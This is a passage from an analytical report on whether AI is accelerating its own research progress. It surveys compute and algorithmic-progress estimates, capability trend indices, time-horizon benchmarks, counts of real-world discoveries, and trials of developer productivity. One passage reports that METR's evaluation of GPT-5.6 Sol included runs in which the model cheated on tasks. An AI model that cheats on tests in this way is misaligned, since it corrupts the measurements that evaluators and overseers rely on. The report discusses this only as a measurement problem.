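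A ceiling like this applies to one model trained on one set of problems. Khatri and colleagues reached a higher ceiling with a larger model, and they raised another ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 just by calculating the model's final layer more precisely. A company can also move on to harder problems when its model has nearly mastered the old ones. The S-curve therefore doesn't show when AI progress will level off.

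*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that the plateau usually appears only with far more compute than most researchers can afford. Before that, a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis fits as well as a curve with a plateau, so each equal gain in score again requires multiplying compute by the same factor. For mathematics, both formulas predict well up to twice the compute used to fit them, which is a short range compared with OpenAI's tenfold increase. Their predictions vary more for coding and planning.

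Models also get better results when they reason for longer, but this takes more inference compute, the compute used to run a finished model. Ord compared two charts that OpenAI published for o1. A hundred times more inference compute raised o1's score on a mathematics contest from about 20% to 80%, while a hundred times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. He estimated that reinforcement learning would have to increase 10,000-fold to match the gain from inference compute.

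That estimate depends on slopes estimated from a few points on charts with no numbers on the compute axis, as Epoch AI notes in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). Better methods can also change the slope. Khatri and colleagues' best recipe had more than twice the slope of a common alternative, though they tested it at a much smaller scale than o1's.

### How fast the inputs are growing

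Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán of Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year. Better chips account for only a small part of this growth, since *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year. Most of the rest has to come from spending, which would need to grow about 3.2-fold a year if companies kept using their chips in the same way.

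At that rate, if a training run costs $100 million today, its successors will cost nearly $10 billion in four years and nearly $100 billion in six. *METR Time Horizons* argues that the expansion can't continue long after 2030, because it would then cost trillions of dollars.

Growth could be limited sooner by how many chips manufacturers can produce and whether data centres have enough electricity to run them. Customers also compete with researchers for the same machines. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* concludes that a compute shortage is likely soon if current trends continue, especially for AI agents that work through long tasks. It predicts that the price of the best models will rise while everyday users switch to smaller ones.

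A company can increase its total spending without using much more compute to train each new model. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, and that better data is the most likely explanation. Data is also an input, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on it, including on practice problems for reinforcement learning. A chart of training compute alone would leave out this spending, so rapid progress with little growth in training compute doesn't show that AI is driving the progress.

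### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress indirectly. They estimate how much capability a given increase in compute should have produced, and attribute the rest of the improvement to better methods. Their figure for algorithmic progress therefore includes the effects of anything they didn't measure, such as better training data.

In 2024, Anson Ho and co-authors estimated from hundreds of language models that pre-training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, a gain of about 2.8 times a year. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and other co-authors tried to measure the gains more directly by looking for newer models that matched older ones with less compute. Their estimates ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, and they considered the method quite unreliable.

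The highest central estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) took models from 2023 to 2025 and, for each level of capability, fitted a line through those that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. Averaging the slopes with subjective weights implied that the compute needed to reach a given level fell 60-fold a year, while the median slope implied 16-fold.

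| Source | What it estimates | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and co-authors, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Direct comparisons of models | 10-fold (median) |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training | 10-fold (2 to 50) |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |

Some of these numbers differ because they measure different things. MIRI's estimate includes post-training, the stage after pre-training that now includes most reinforcement learning, and it measures how much less compute later models need to catch up with earlier ones. Catching up is easier when a developer can use distillation, which means training a small model on a stronger model's answers. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of an older model, BERT, with 3% of its training compute. Distillation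 reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing abilities, but somebody has to build the stronger model first. MIRI's 60-fold figure is therefore a poor estimate of how fast better methods improve the best models, the rate that matters most for compounding.

Estimates of the same kind of progress can differ widely. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu found that choosing an easy or a difficult target score could change the estimated rate about tenfold. Early models can reach an easy target if they have enough compute, which makes later methods look less useful. Developers also publish little about their training compute, so a trend line may depend on only a handful of models, as did one that implied progress of 30,000-fold a year.

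Statistical models can use more data, but they need stronger assumptions. Ho's model assumes that all companies have equally good methods at any given time. But the companies with the most compute may also have the best methods, which makes it hard to separate their effects. Parker Whitfill argues that correcting for this could make the estimated rate as much as nine times slower.

### Progress that depends on scale

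Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the innovations behind Ho's 22,000-fold gain. They trained small models with and without certain improvements to measure how much compute each one saved. Most saved less than half the compute, and together the tested improvements gave less than a tenfold gain.

They found a much larger gain in the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. This gain grows with scale because adding compute reduces loss faster for transformers than for LSTMs. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

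Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2023, accounted for a 3,360-fold total gain since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year. The transformer and the switch from Kaplan's to Hoffmann's way of dividing compute made up 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. A developer still on a tiny budget of 10^16 operations would have gained only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law, the steady doubling of chip power, would deliver in ten years.

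Their method also shows how much the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline algorithm. Suppose a company trains larger and larger transformers, all with one further improvement worth a constant factor of two. Its algorithms appear to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, because the transformer's advantage keeps growing with scale, but not at all when compared with ordinary transformers.

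The study's main weakness is that its experiments were small. Its largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI objects that the results have to be extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude in compute. The study also leaves out most improvements in data and all of reinforcement learning. But other evidence supports the idea that some methods need scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts the transformer's advantage at 10- to 50-fold at large scale, and describes other compute-dependent methods that gave little benefit, or even did harm, when tested with little compute.

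If much of the measured progress came from using a few old ideas at larger scale, that is a further reason to think estimates of r are too high. AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips might struggle to discover the best methods as well as to use them.

### Could inputs explain the whole trend?

Progress can be exponential without any help from AI, and the rates estimated above show how fast it could be. Suppose training compute grows 4.1-fold a year and human researchers make training three times as efficient each year. Effective compute then grows about 12-fold a year, which corresponds to a gain of 16 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If the time horizon doubles with every five points, it becomes nearly ten times as long each year. Researchers could keep up this rate of algorithmic progress, even as ideas get harder to find, if companies keep hiring quickly enough.

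This calculation shows that the explanation is possible, but it can't show that it is correct, because its conversion rates come from years in which AI was already helping some researchers. Dividing the credit between compute and algorithms is harder still. Cunningham and colleagues write the usual assumption as

capability = A · T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. In their extreme case of dependence on scale, this becomes

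capability = min(A, T) · T

If the company lacks the compute to take full advantage of its existing algorithms, capability equals T², so four times the compute produces 16 times the capability. An analyst using the usual formula would credit a factor of four to better algorithms, although nobody had improved them. If compute grew fourfold every year, the analyst would infer steady exponential algorithmic progress.

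Compute and research effort have been growing together, so a change in one of them would be more informative than several more years of the same trend. Suppose training compute stopped growing in the example above. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the index would rise by about 7 points a year instead of 16, or less if the algorithmic gains depended on scale. If the index still rose by 16 points, algorithms or data would have to be improving 12-fold a year, and AI doing much more of the research would be a strong candidate for the cause.

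Continued progress during a long chip shortage would be much better evidence for compounding than a slowdown would be against it. A chip shortage limits experiments as well as training, so progress could slow even if AI had been contributing a lot. A power shortage would have a similar effect, since companies would have chips they couldn't run. Funding cuts would reduce chips, staff and data together, so it would be even harder to tell which of these had been driving progress.

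Hoffmann's formula predicts that a shortage of text would limit the gains from larger models. Even an infinitely large model trained on the same 1.4 trillion tokens as Chinchilla would remove only about a third of Chinchilla's reducible error under the published fit, or about half under the corrected one. But companies can reuse text, generate more of it, or turn to reinforcement learning. If progress slowed and then recovered when they found a new source of data, that would suggest data had been the limit.

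### Ord's forecast of a slowdown

Ord expects that companies will not be able to keep scaling up reinforcement learning rapidly. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, in February 2026, he estimated that they could increase its compute about tenfold before it matched that of pre-training, and perhaps tenfold again after that. He therefore predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He also warned that METR's time horizons, which largely ignore cost, might keep rising because companies were spending more on inference.

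A company pays to train a model once and can spread that cost over many customers, but it pays for inference every time the model produces a long chain of reasoning. If progress depends on ever longer reasoning, new abilities may be too expensive for most uses. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) find in *The Price of Progress* that much of the recent progress on benchmarks required more expensive models, although the price of reaching any given score fell very quickly.

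Epoch AI replies that high costs are temporary. It estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls 5- to 10-fold a year. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens in April 2025 to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. GPT-5.2 had a higher price per token, so the total cost fell by about two-thirds in those eight months. The trend may overstate the savings, because cheap distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than on other tasks. The trend also covers only abilities that models already have, so falling costs don't guarantee that the best models will keep improving at the same rate.

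Longer tasks need more compute, just as they need more human time. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that this explains much of the rise in inference bills, and that most recent progress probably doesn't come from unsustainable spending. Redwood Research separately estimates that the best models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for about 3% of what a human would cost, and that this share hasn't risen as the tasks have got longer. If the share began to rise while time horizons kept growing, Ord's explanation would become more convincing.

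## Whether capability trends have steepened

Growing inputs could produce fast, steady progress without help from AI, so a change in the rate of progress is better evidence of compounding than the rate itself. On the main public measures, progress sped up in 2024, around the time companies began training models to reason at length before answering. Those measures show no clear second change since then, although by 2026 the best models had become too capable for some of the tests to measure.

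### How the measures connect old and new models

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can compare GPT-4 with the best models of 2026, even though no single benchmark suits both, because its benchmarks overlap. Suppose an old model scores 20% and a middle model scores 80% on a test with the same slope as ARC-AGI, which puts them 13 ECI points apart. If the middle model scores 20% and a new model scores 80% on a harder test with that slope, they are also 13 points apart, so the new model is 26 points ahead of the old one.

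Because Epoch AI fits all the scores together, new results can shift old ones. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 154.0 in the data for Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which ends in December 2025, to 153.1 in the data Epoch AI downloaded in September 2026. GPT-5.2's score rose from 152.0 to 153.3. Early scores are less certain. The 90% interval for GPT-4 is still more than nine points wide, or about eight months of progress at the recent rate.

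METR fits its time-horizon curve to about eight runs on each of more than a hundred tasks. The curve can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a 16-hour horizon and a β of 0.8 has an 80% chance of completing a task of 2.8 hours. If β is 0.6, the task has to be as short as 1.6 hours. Two models can therefore have the same 50% horizon and differ a good deal in how reliable they are on shorter work.

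### The bend in 2024

Epoch AI looked for a change of pace among the 17 models that set a new record on its index between December 2021 and December 2025. It compared one straight line through their scores with two connected lines, trying 5,000 dates for the join. The two lines fit best when they joined on 8 April 2024. The top score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, so the rate increased by almost 90%.

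A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, because it has more parameters. Epoch AI therefore compared them using two standard statistical scores that penalise extra parameters. Both favoured the bend, one by a factor of 13.5 and the other by 5.7. The bend was also favoured in 80 to 90% of trials in which Epoch AI resampled the data at random. This is fairly good evidence that progress sped up, but the size of the change is very uncertain. The 90% range for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the range for its date is March 2023 to August 2024.

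A trend can also steepen in ways other than a single bend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight curves, including several that steepen continuously and one that reaches infinity on a finite date. It applied them to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index from the WeirdML machine-learning problems. It fitted each curve to the early data, checked the curve's predictions for the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. This penalises flexible curves that match past data but forecast badly.

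On three of the measures, two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all the others, predicted scores best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The exception was WeirdML, where a single straight line fitted best. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not focused their recent training on such conditions. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change in slope hard to detect.

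Epoch AI couldn't rule out steadily steepening curves, because several fit individual measures nearly as well. But its September 2026 update found that the frontier of reasoning models had so far advanced at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

The two analyses appear to disagree about when the change happened, since OpenAI released the first reasoning models five months after April 2024. Most of this disagreement comes from the method of Epoch AI's first analysis, which forced the two lines to meet. Such a fit cannot represent a sudden jump and will tend to date one too early. In the September 2026 analysis, the reasoning line is 4.7 points above the other line on the day OpenAI released o1-mini. If we extend the reasoning line backwards, the two cross in early February 2024, seven months before the public could use any reasoning model.

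### The choice of start date

METR's data also show faster recent progress, but how much faster depends heavily on which models are included. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three doubling times for the 50% horizon, all calculated in January 2026. The last column shows how long the horizon would take to grow from 16 hours to 160 hours (about four weeks of full-time work) at each rate.

| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth per year | Time from 16 to 160 hours |
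|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 21 months |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 14 months |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 10 months |

All three trends end with the same models. If the pace increased in 2024, a line that starts in 2019 averages the slower and faster years, so it understates the current rate. Starting in 2024 avoids this, but it leaves fewer models, so one unusually good or bad result has more influence. An analyst who picks the start date after seeing the data can also easily mistake a chance run of good results for a new trend.

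The choice of tasks also affects the measured trend. METR's older set of tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days since 2023, while the new set gave 131 days with mostly the same models. So some of the apparent speed-up since METR's original estimate of seven months came from changing the tasks.

Later estimates of the doubling time are longer than 89 days. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, put the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months, and in June Anthropic put that of the time horizon at roughly four months. At four months, the horizon grows eightfold a year. Dror Poleg, a writer who charts METR's results, fits a doubling time of about 129 days to models from 2023 through April 2026. That is almost the same as in January, so the new models of early 2026 barely changed the longer trend.

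The ECI is just as sensitive over short periods. These rates come from the scores of the record-setting reasoning models at the start and end of each period.

| Period | First and last model | Points gained | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 to April 2025 | o1-mini to o3 | 10.4 | 17.6 |
| April to October 2025 | o3 to GPT-5 Pro | 3.2 | 6.8 |
| October 2025 to April 2026 | GPT-5 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro | 11.4 | 21.1 |
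| April to June 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro to Claude Fable 5 | 0.8 | 6.0 |

A straight line of 14 points a year fits the whole period well. Progress appears to triple from the second period to the third and then fall sharply in the fourth, but these swings depend too much on the timing of a few releases to show a change in the trend.

### When models outgrow the tasks

METR's most recent measurements are its least precise. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the values in METR's data file as of October 2026, with 95% confidence intervals.

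| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
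| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

Claude Opus 4.6 attracted attention because its 50% time horizon was twice that of GPT-5.2, but at 80% reliability it led by only four minutes. In a discussion under *METR Time Horizons*, one reader noted that Opus 4.6 was almost exactly on the existing 80% trend, and another reported that some METR staff suspected the recent 50% figures were noisy.

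The wide intervals come from a shortage of hard tasks. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks long enough for the model to fail. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on the model's ability, so the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact. Todd says the longest task is 30 hours. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* calls for tasks that take people from 16 hours to five days. It argues that the existing intervals are good enough to show a trend over several years but too wide for shorter periods, including the few months that most of the current argument is about.

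Cheating can affect horizon estimates even more than the lack of long tasks. In June 2026 METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a 50% horizon of about 11 hours or of more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated runs in which the model cheated. At a doubling time of four months, the gap is about a year and a half of progress. METR doesn't consider either figure robust.

The tests may also miss real gains. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* credits much of the practical improvement during 2025 to better harnesses, the software that lets a model use tools, edit files and run code. METR measures most models with its own harness, so its trend can underestimate what programmers get from Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. But code that passes an automated test is often not good enough for real work. METR found in March 2026 that maintainers of software projects would reject roughly half of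 the AI-written changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark.

The size of the 2024 speed-up also depends on the scale used to measure it. Epoch AI's method found a speed-up of about 90% on its index and only 40% on the older version of METR's time horizon, with the bend in October 2024. *General capability* adds, in discussing the 2024 acceleration, that benchmarks are partly shaped by the models they measure. Researchers tend to write tests that current models can partly do, and companies then train their models for similar problems. The ECI, METR's tasks and Epoch AI's mathematics index all lean towards programming or mathematics, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than if they covered unrelated skills.

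Models can master a benchmark within months even if progress isn't accelerating. If capability rises at a steady 14 points a year, the best model would go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI in about eleven months. On a test with twice the slope, meaning that scores rise twice as steeply with capability, it would take less than six. A test usually has a steep slope if its questions are similar in difficulty, because a model that can answer one can soon answer most of them. For evidence of acceleration, we would need to see models master newer tests faster than older ones with the same slope and a similar starting score.

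### Was the gain from reasoning models temporary?

Reasoning models explain the 2024 bend better than AI speeding up its own research does. The models available to researchers before then were much weaker, and studies had found no clear gain in productivity even by early 2025. WeirdML, the one measure without a visible bend, also fits this explanation because it tests models under conditions that the new training didn't target. However, Epoch AI warns that several changes came within a few months of each other, including more reinforcement learning and more compute for answering questions, so the label "reasoning" covers more than one cause.

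There may still have been some weak feedback. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own successful attempts at a problem, and a better model succeeds more often. But people invented the method and paid for the extra compute, and the improvement could have happened even if AI made no researcher more productive.

A new method can improve models once, or it can make progress faster for as long as companies keep expanding it. The data seem to show both a one-time gain of 4.7 points at the launch of o1-mini and a steeper trend afterwards that has continued for nearly two years. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that doubling times will return to seven months in 2026 or 2027, as the gains from expanding reinforcement learning fade. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months would leave time horizons about ten times longer than the older trend predicts. If the old pace then resumed, companies would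 stay about two years ahead of the older trend but would not get further ahead.

The ECI showed no such slowdown by September 2026. A slower rate in the next year would favour the temporary explanation, but it would not by itself rule out compounding, because AI could be helping even as the gains from reinforcement learning ran out. If the rate held at 14 points, reinforcement learning could still have room to grow, or something else, such as AI assistance or better data, could have replaced it as a source of gains.

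### Has progress sped up again in 2026?

Todd asked this question after Anthropic announced Mythos, about two months after Opus 4.6. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, Mythos looked like about six months of progress in two. Todd considers four explanations. Mythos might be a fluke, or the product of an unusually large increase in training compute. Models might have learned general planning skills that carry over to much longer tasks, or AI might already have made Anthropic's researchers far more productive. He finds a fluke or a compute increase most plausible. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests a much larger model, and Anthropic could not repeat an increase of that size every few months. He also estimates that AI had made research about 1.2 times faster overall, but a company would need a speedup of roughly three times to make six months of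 progress in two.

Computing prices were another possible sign. Todd reports that the cost of renting AI chips, which had been falling by about 30% a year, rose by 30% in four months. Prices should rise if each chip can run more valuable AI workers. They would also rise if a popular coding product launched before enough new data centres were ready. Todd leaves both possibilities open.

He named several results that would help settle the question, and some are now available. From the correlation between METR's results and Anthropic's index, he expected Mythos to have a horizon of about 40 hours at 50% reliability and 6 hours at 80%. METR estimated 17.4 and 3.1 hours. Both estimates are lower than his, but their intervals include his numbers, and 3.1 hours is more than double the previous best result at 80%. METR's data therefore neither confirm nor rule out an acceleration at Mythos.

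The next releases were close to the existing trend on the ECI. GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April, was 1.6 points above Epoch AI's line, and Claude Fable 5, released in June, was half a point above it. Both models helped determine the line, so their closeness to it is not an independent test. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, both released in July, were each about two points below it. In September, Epoch AI scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 167, less than two points above the extended line.

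We can use the same line to estimate how large a change in the rate of progress we could have detected with the ECI. If the rate had doubled at the start of 2026, the frontier should have reached about 168 by the release of Fable 5, above Epoch AI's 90% range of 159 to 167 for that date. If the rate had risen by half, the frontier should have reached about 165, which is within the range. Fable 5 scored 162.5. The public ECI is therefore hard to reconcile with a doubling of the rate in early 2026, but a 50% increase could easily have gone undetected. The index also excludes models that companies have kept private.

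Other tests show rapid gains. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May 2026, found that new models were ahead of AISI's earlier trend on hacking tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports an even larger surprise on tasks where a model must answer without writing out its reasoning. The same team's median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that time horizons on these tasks could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, and the team estimated 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra's horizon in September 2026 was probably between 15 and 40 minutes.

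The Astra result is interesting because longer written reasoning can't explain it, though a larger model or better training could. The result comes from a single model. Astra also solved nearly all the tasks, so the estimate's full range is wide, from 8 minutes to an hour. Even 8 minutes would be well ahead of the forecast for 2028.

### Discoveries in the real world

If AI were speeding up research in general, people should also be making more discoveries outside benchmarks. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) collects public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms, and checks whether their pace changed around January 2026. It includes discoveries for which nobody credited AI, because AI may have helped with those too. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain.

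The increase is clearest for software vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker might use. The table compares the 2025 total with the count partway through 2026, adjusted for the shorter period. cURL is a tool for transferring data, and OpenSSL is an encryption library.

| Software | 2025 | 2026 so far | Annual rate compared with 2025 | Share marked as AI finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (to 24 June) | 8.3 times | 42% |
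| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (to 5 August) | 10.9 times | 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (to 4 August) | 2.8 times | 11% |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 (to 11 August) | 2.5 times | 1.3% |

Flaws credited to AI don't account for the whole rise. Even without them, people were reporting flaws in cURL nearly five times as fast as in 2025. Some reporters may have used AI without mentioning it, and others may have searched harder because they feared that attackers had AI. Companies also spent heavily on the search. Anthropic, for example, offered up to $100 million in usage credits for finding and fixing vulnerabilities with Mythos. The number of flaws is also a poor measure of their importance. In the first half of 2026, the number of disclosed flaws grew by 45%, but the number that attackers are known to have exploited grew by only 10%. That gap may narrow, since attackers may take months or years to exploit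 a new flaw.

METR thinks mathematics has probably accelerated, but finds this harder to measure. Monthly submissions in combinatorics to the preprint site arXiv rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July. But more papers do not necessarily mean more discoveries, because AI makes papers easier to write. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) found that arXiv papers in several fields did not contain more figures, tables or theorems than before. This is only weak evidence against acceleration in mathematics, because the number of papers also rose.

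Lists of open problems are harder to inflate. In 2026, mathematicians and AI systems solved one problem on Stephen Smale's 1998 list of problems for the next century, and one and a half on Ben Green's list of 100, with AI contributing to each. People had previously solved just under two of Green's problems a year, so a few results are not enough to establish a new rate. Solutions to problems on Paul Erdős's much longer list increased in 2026, with many coming from AI, but there was also an unexplained increase in 2024. METR dated these solutions only roughly, by the year of the paper cited for each.

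Algorithmic progress matters most for compounding, but METR found no clear acceleration in any of seven series that track it. AI systems have made five contributions to the nanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible, but these account for a fairly small share of the total gain. The startup Hiverge used AI to cut the record time in an image-classifier training competition by about 23%, which is not unusual by that competition's past standards. The chess program Stockfish has gained around 50 rating points a year since 2013, and its developers credit a language model with only one change, which made the program 0.6% faster.

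METR calls this somewhat puzzling, because in January 2026 researchers used a simple AI method to improve on the best known results for all five optimisation problems they tried. Some of the seven series may be poor places to look for an effect from AI. For example, the theoretical speed of matrix multiplication has improved very little since 1990, and the Gurobi company reports the speed of its optimisation software only once a year. A competition can also get harder as its entrants use up the easy improvements, so AI might be helping more even if the pace of progress stays constant.

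Secrecy is a more serious problem, because AI companies can use a better training method without publishing it and have good reason to do so. Google DeepMind has said that its AlphaEvolve system cut Gemini's training time by 1%, and OpenAI has said that GPT-5.6 Sol launched and monitored a training process that made text generation more than 15% more efficient. The public series may not reflect either improvement, or any larger ones the companies have kept secret.

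## Experiments and field studies of AI-assisted research

Public records of discoveries can't show how much AI contributed to them. A randomised trial measures this more directly, because chance decides which work people do with AI. The best-known such trial, from early 2025, found that AI made programmers slower. The tools have improved a great deal since, so the trial is now mostly useful as a baseline and as evidence that people can badly misjudge their own productivity.

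### METR's trials

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) is a METR study of 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. Because the developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, AI could not improve the results just by writing longer code or splitting one change into several.

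The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had predicted that AI would cut the time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted savings of 39% and 38%. The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, so their mistake was specifically about AI. Staff at AI companies could be making the same mistake when they estimate their own gains in surveys.

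The developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code, and thought more reliable models could reverse it.

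METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 times |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 times |
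| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 times |

The returning developers appear to have gone from a slowdown to a speed-up, but both of the later intervals include zero. METR also considers the new data unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. More of them refused to take part, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two.

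Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts five of them to nine hours each and the other five to two hours each, reducing the total from 100 hours to 55, a saving of 45%. If the developer submits only the first five tasks to a trial, the trial will show a saving of 10%, even if it is run perfectly. Randomisation can't correct this, because it happens after the developer has chosen the tasks.

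METR thinks the problem affected a minority of developers and tasks, but that minority probably includes the people who gain most from AI. Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they had to work without AI. Others ran several AI agents at once and struggled to say how long any one task took. METR concludes that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but that its data are very weak evidence of how much. It is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which each developer uses AI for everything or for nothing. The second design would stop people from withholding tasks, but it would probably discourage even more of them from joining.

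### Evidence from ordinary work

Records of ordinary work include people who would refuse to join a trial, but the workers choose when to use AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at an unnamed software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests (proposed changes to shared code, which colleagues usually review before merging) per engineer within a year. The company did not limit the use of AI tools, so He, Agarwal and colleagues regard their results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

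The average developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of this rise could have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026.

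The gain averaged 1.22 times over all the months since each developer started using AI. Two stricter methods, which compare AI users only with developers who had not yet started, put this average at 1.14 and 1.18, and neither result is statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use, because they attribute the steep company-wide rise of early 2026 to the date instead of to AI.

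The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting up their work, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. In code projects started since 2022, AI raised output by 44%, but in older ones the estimated increase was only 12% and could be due to chance. This may help explain METR's first result, since the projects in that trial were ten years old on average.

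The gain also grew, from about 1.5 times after three months of using AI to 2 times after nine. Whether this growth came from practice or from better models matters for compounding, because practice with a given model can raise productivity only so far, whereas better models could keep raising it. The researchers could not separate the two, even though Anthropic released three important models during the study. When they tested a month with no release, they found an apparent effect as large as those of the real releases. Spending may also have contributed. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the average monthly Claude Code bill per developer rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold.

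Better tools seem to produce larger gains in coding. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI. Autocomplete tools raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the total gain to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%.

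Much less of the gain reached finished software. The table shows the combined effect of all three kinds of tool.

| What Demirer and colleagues counted | Multiple of the level without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

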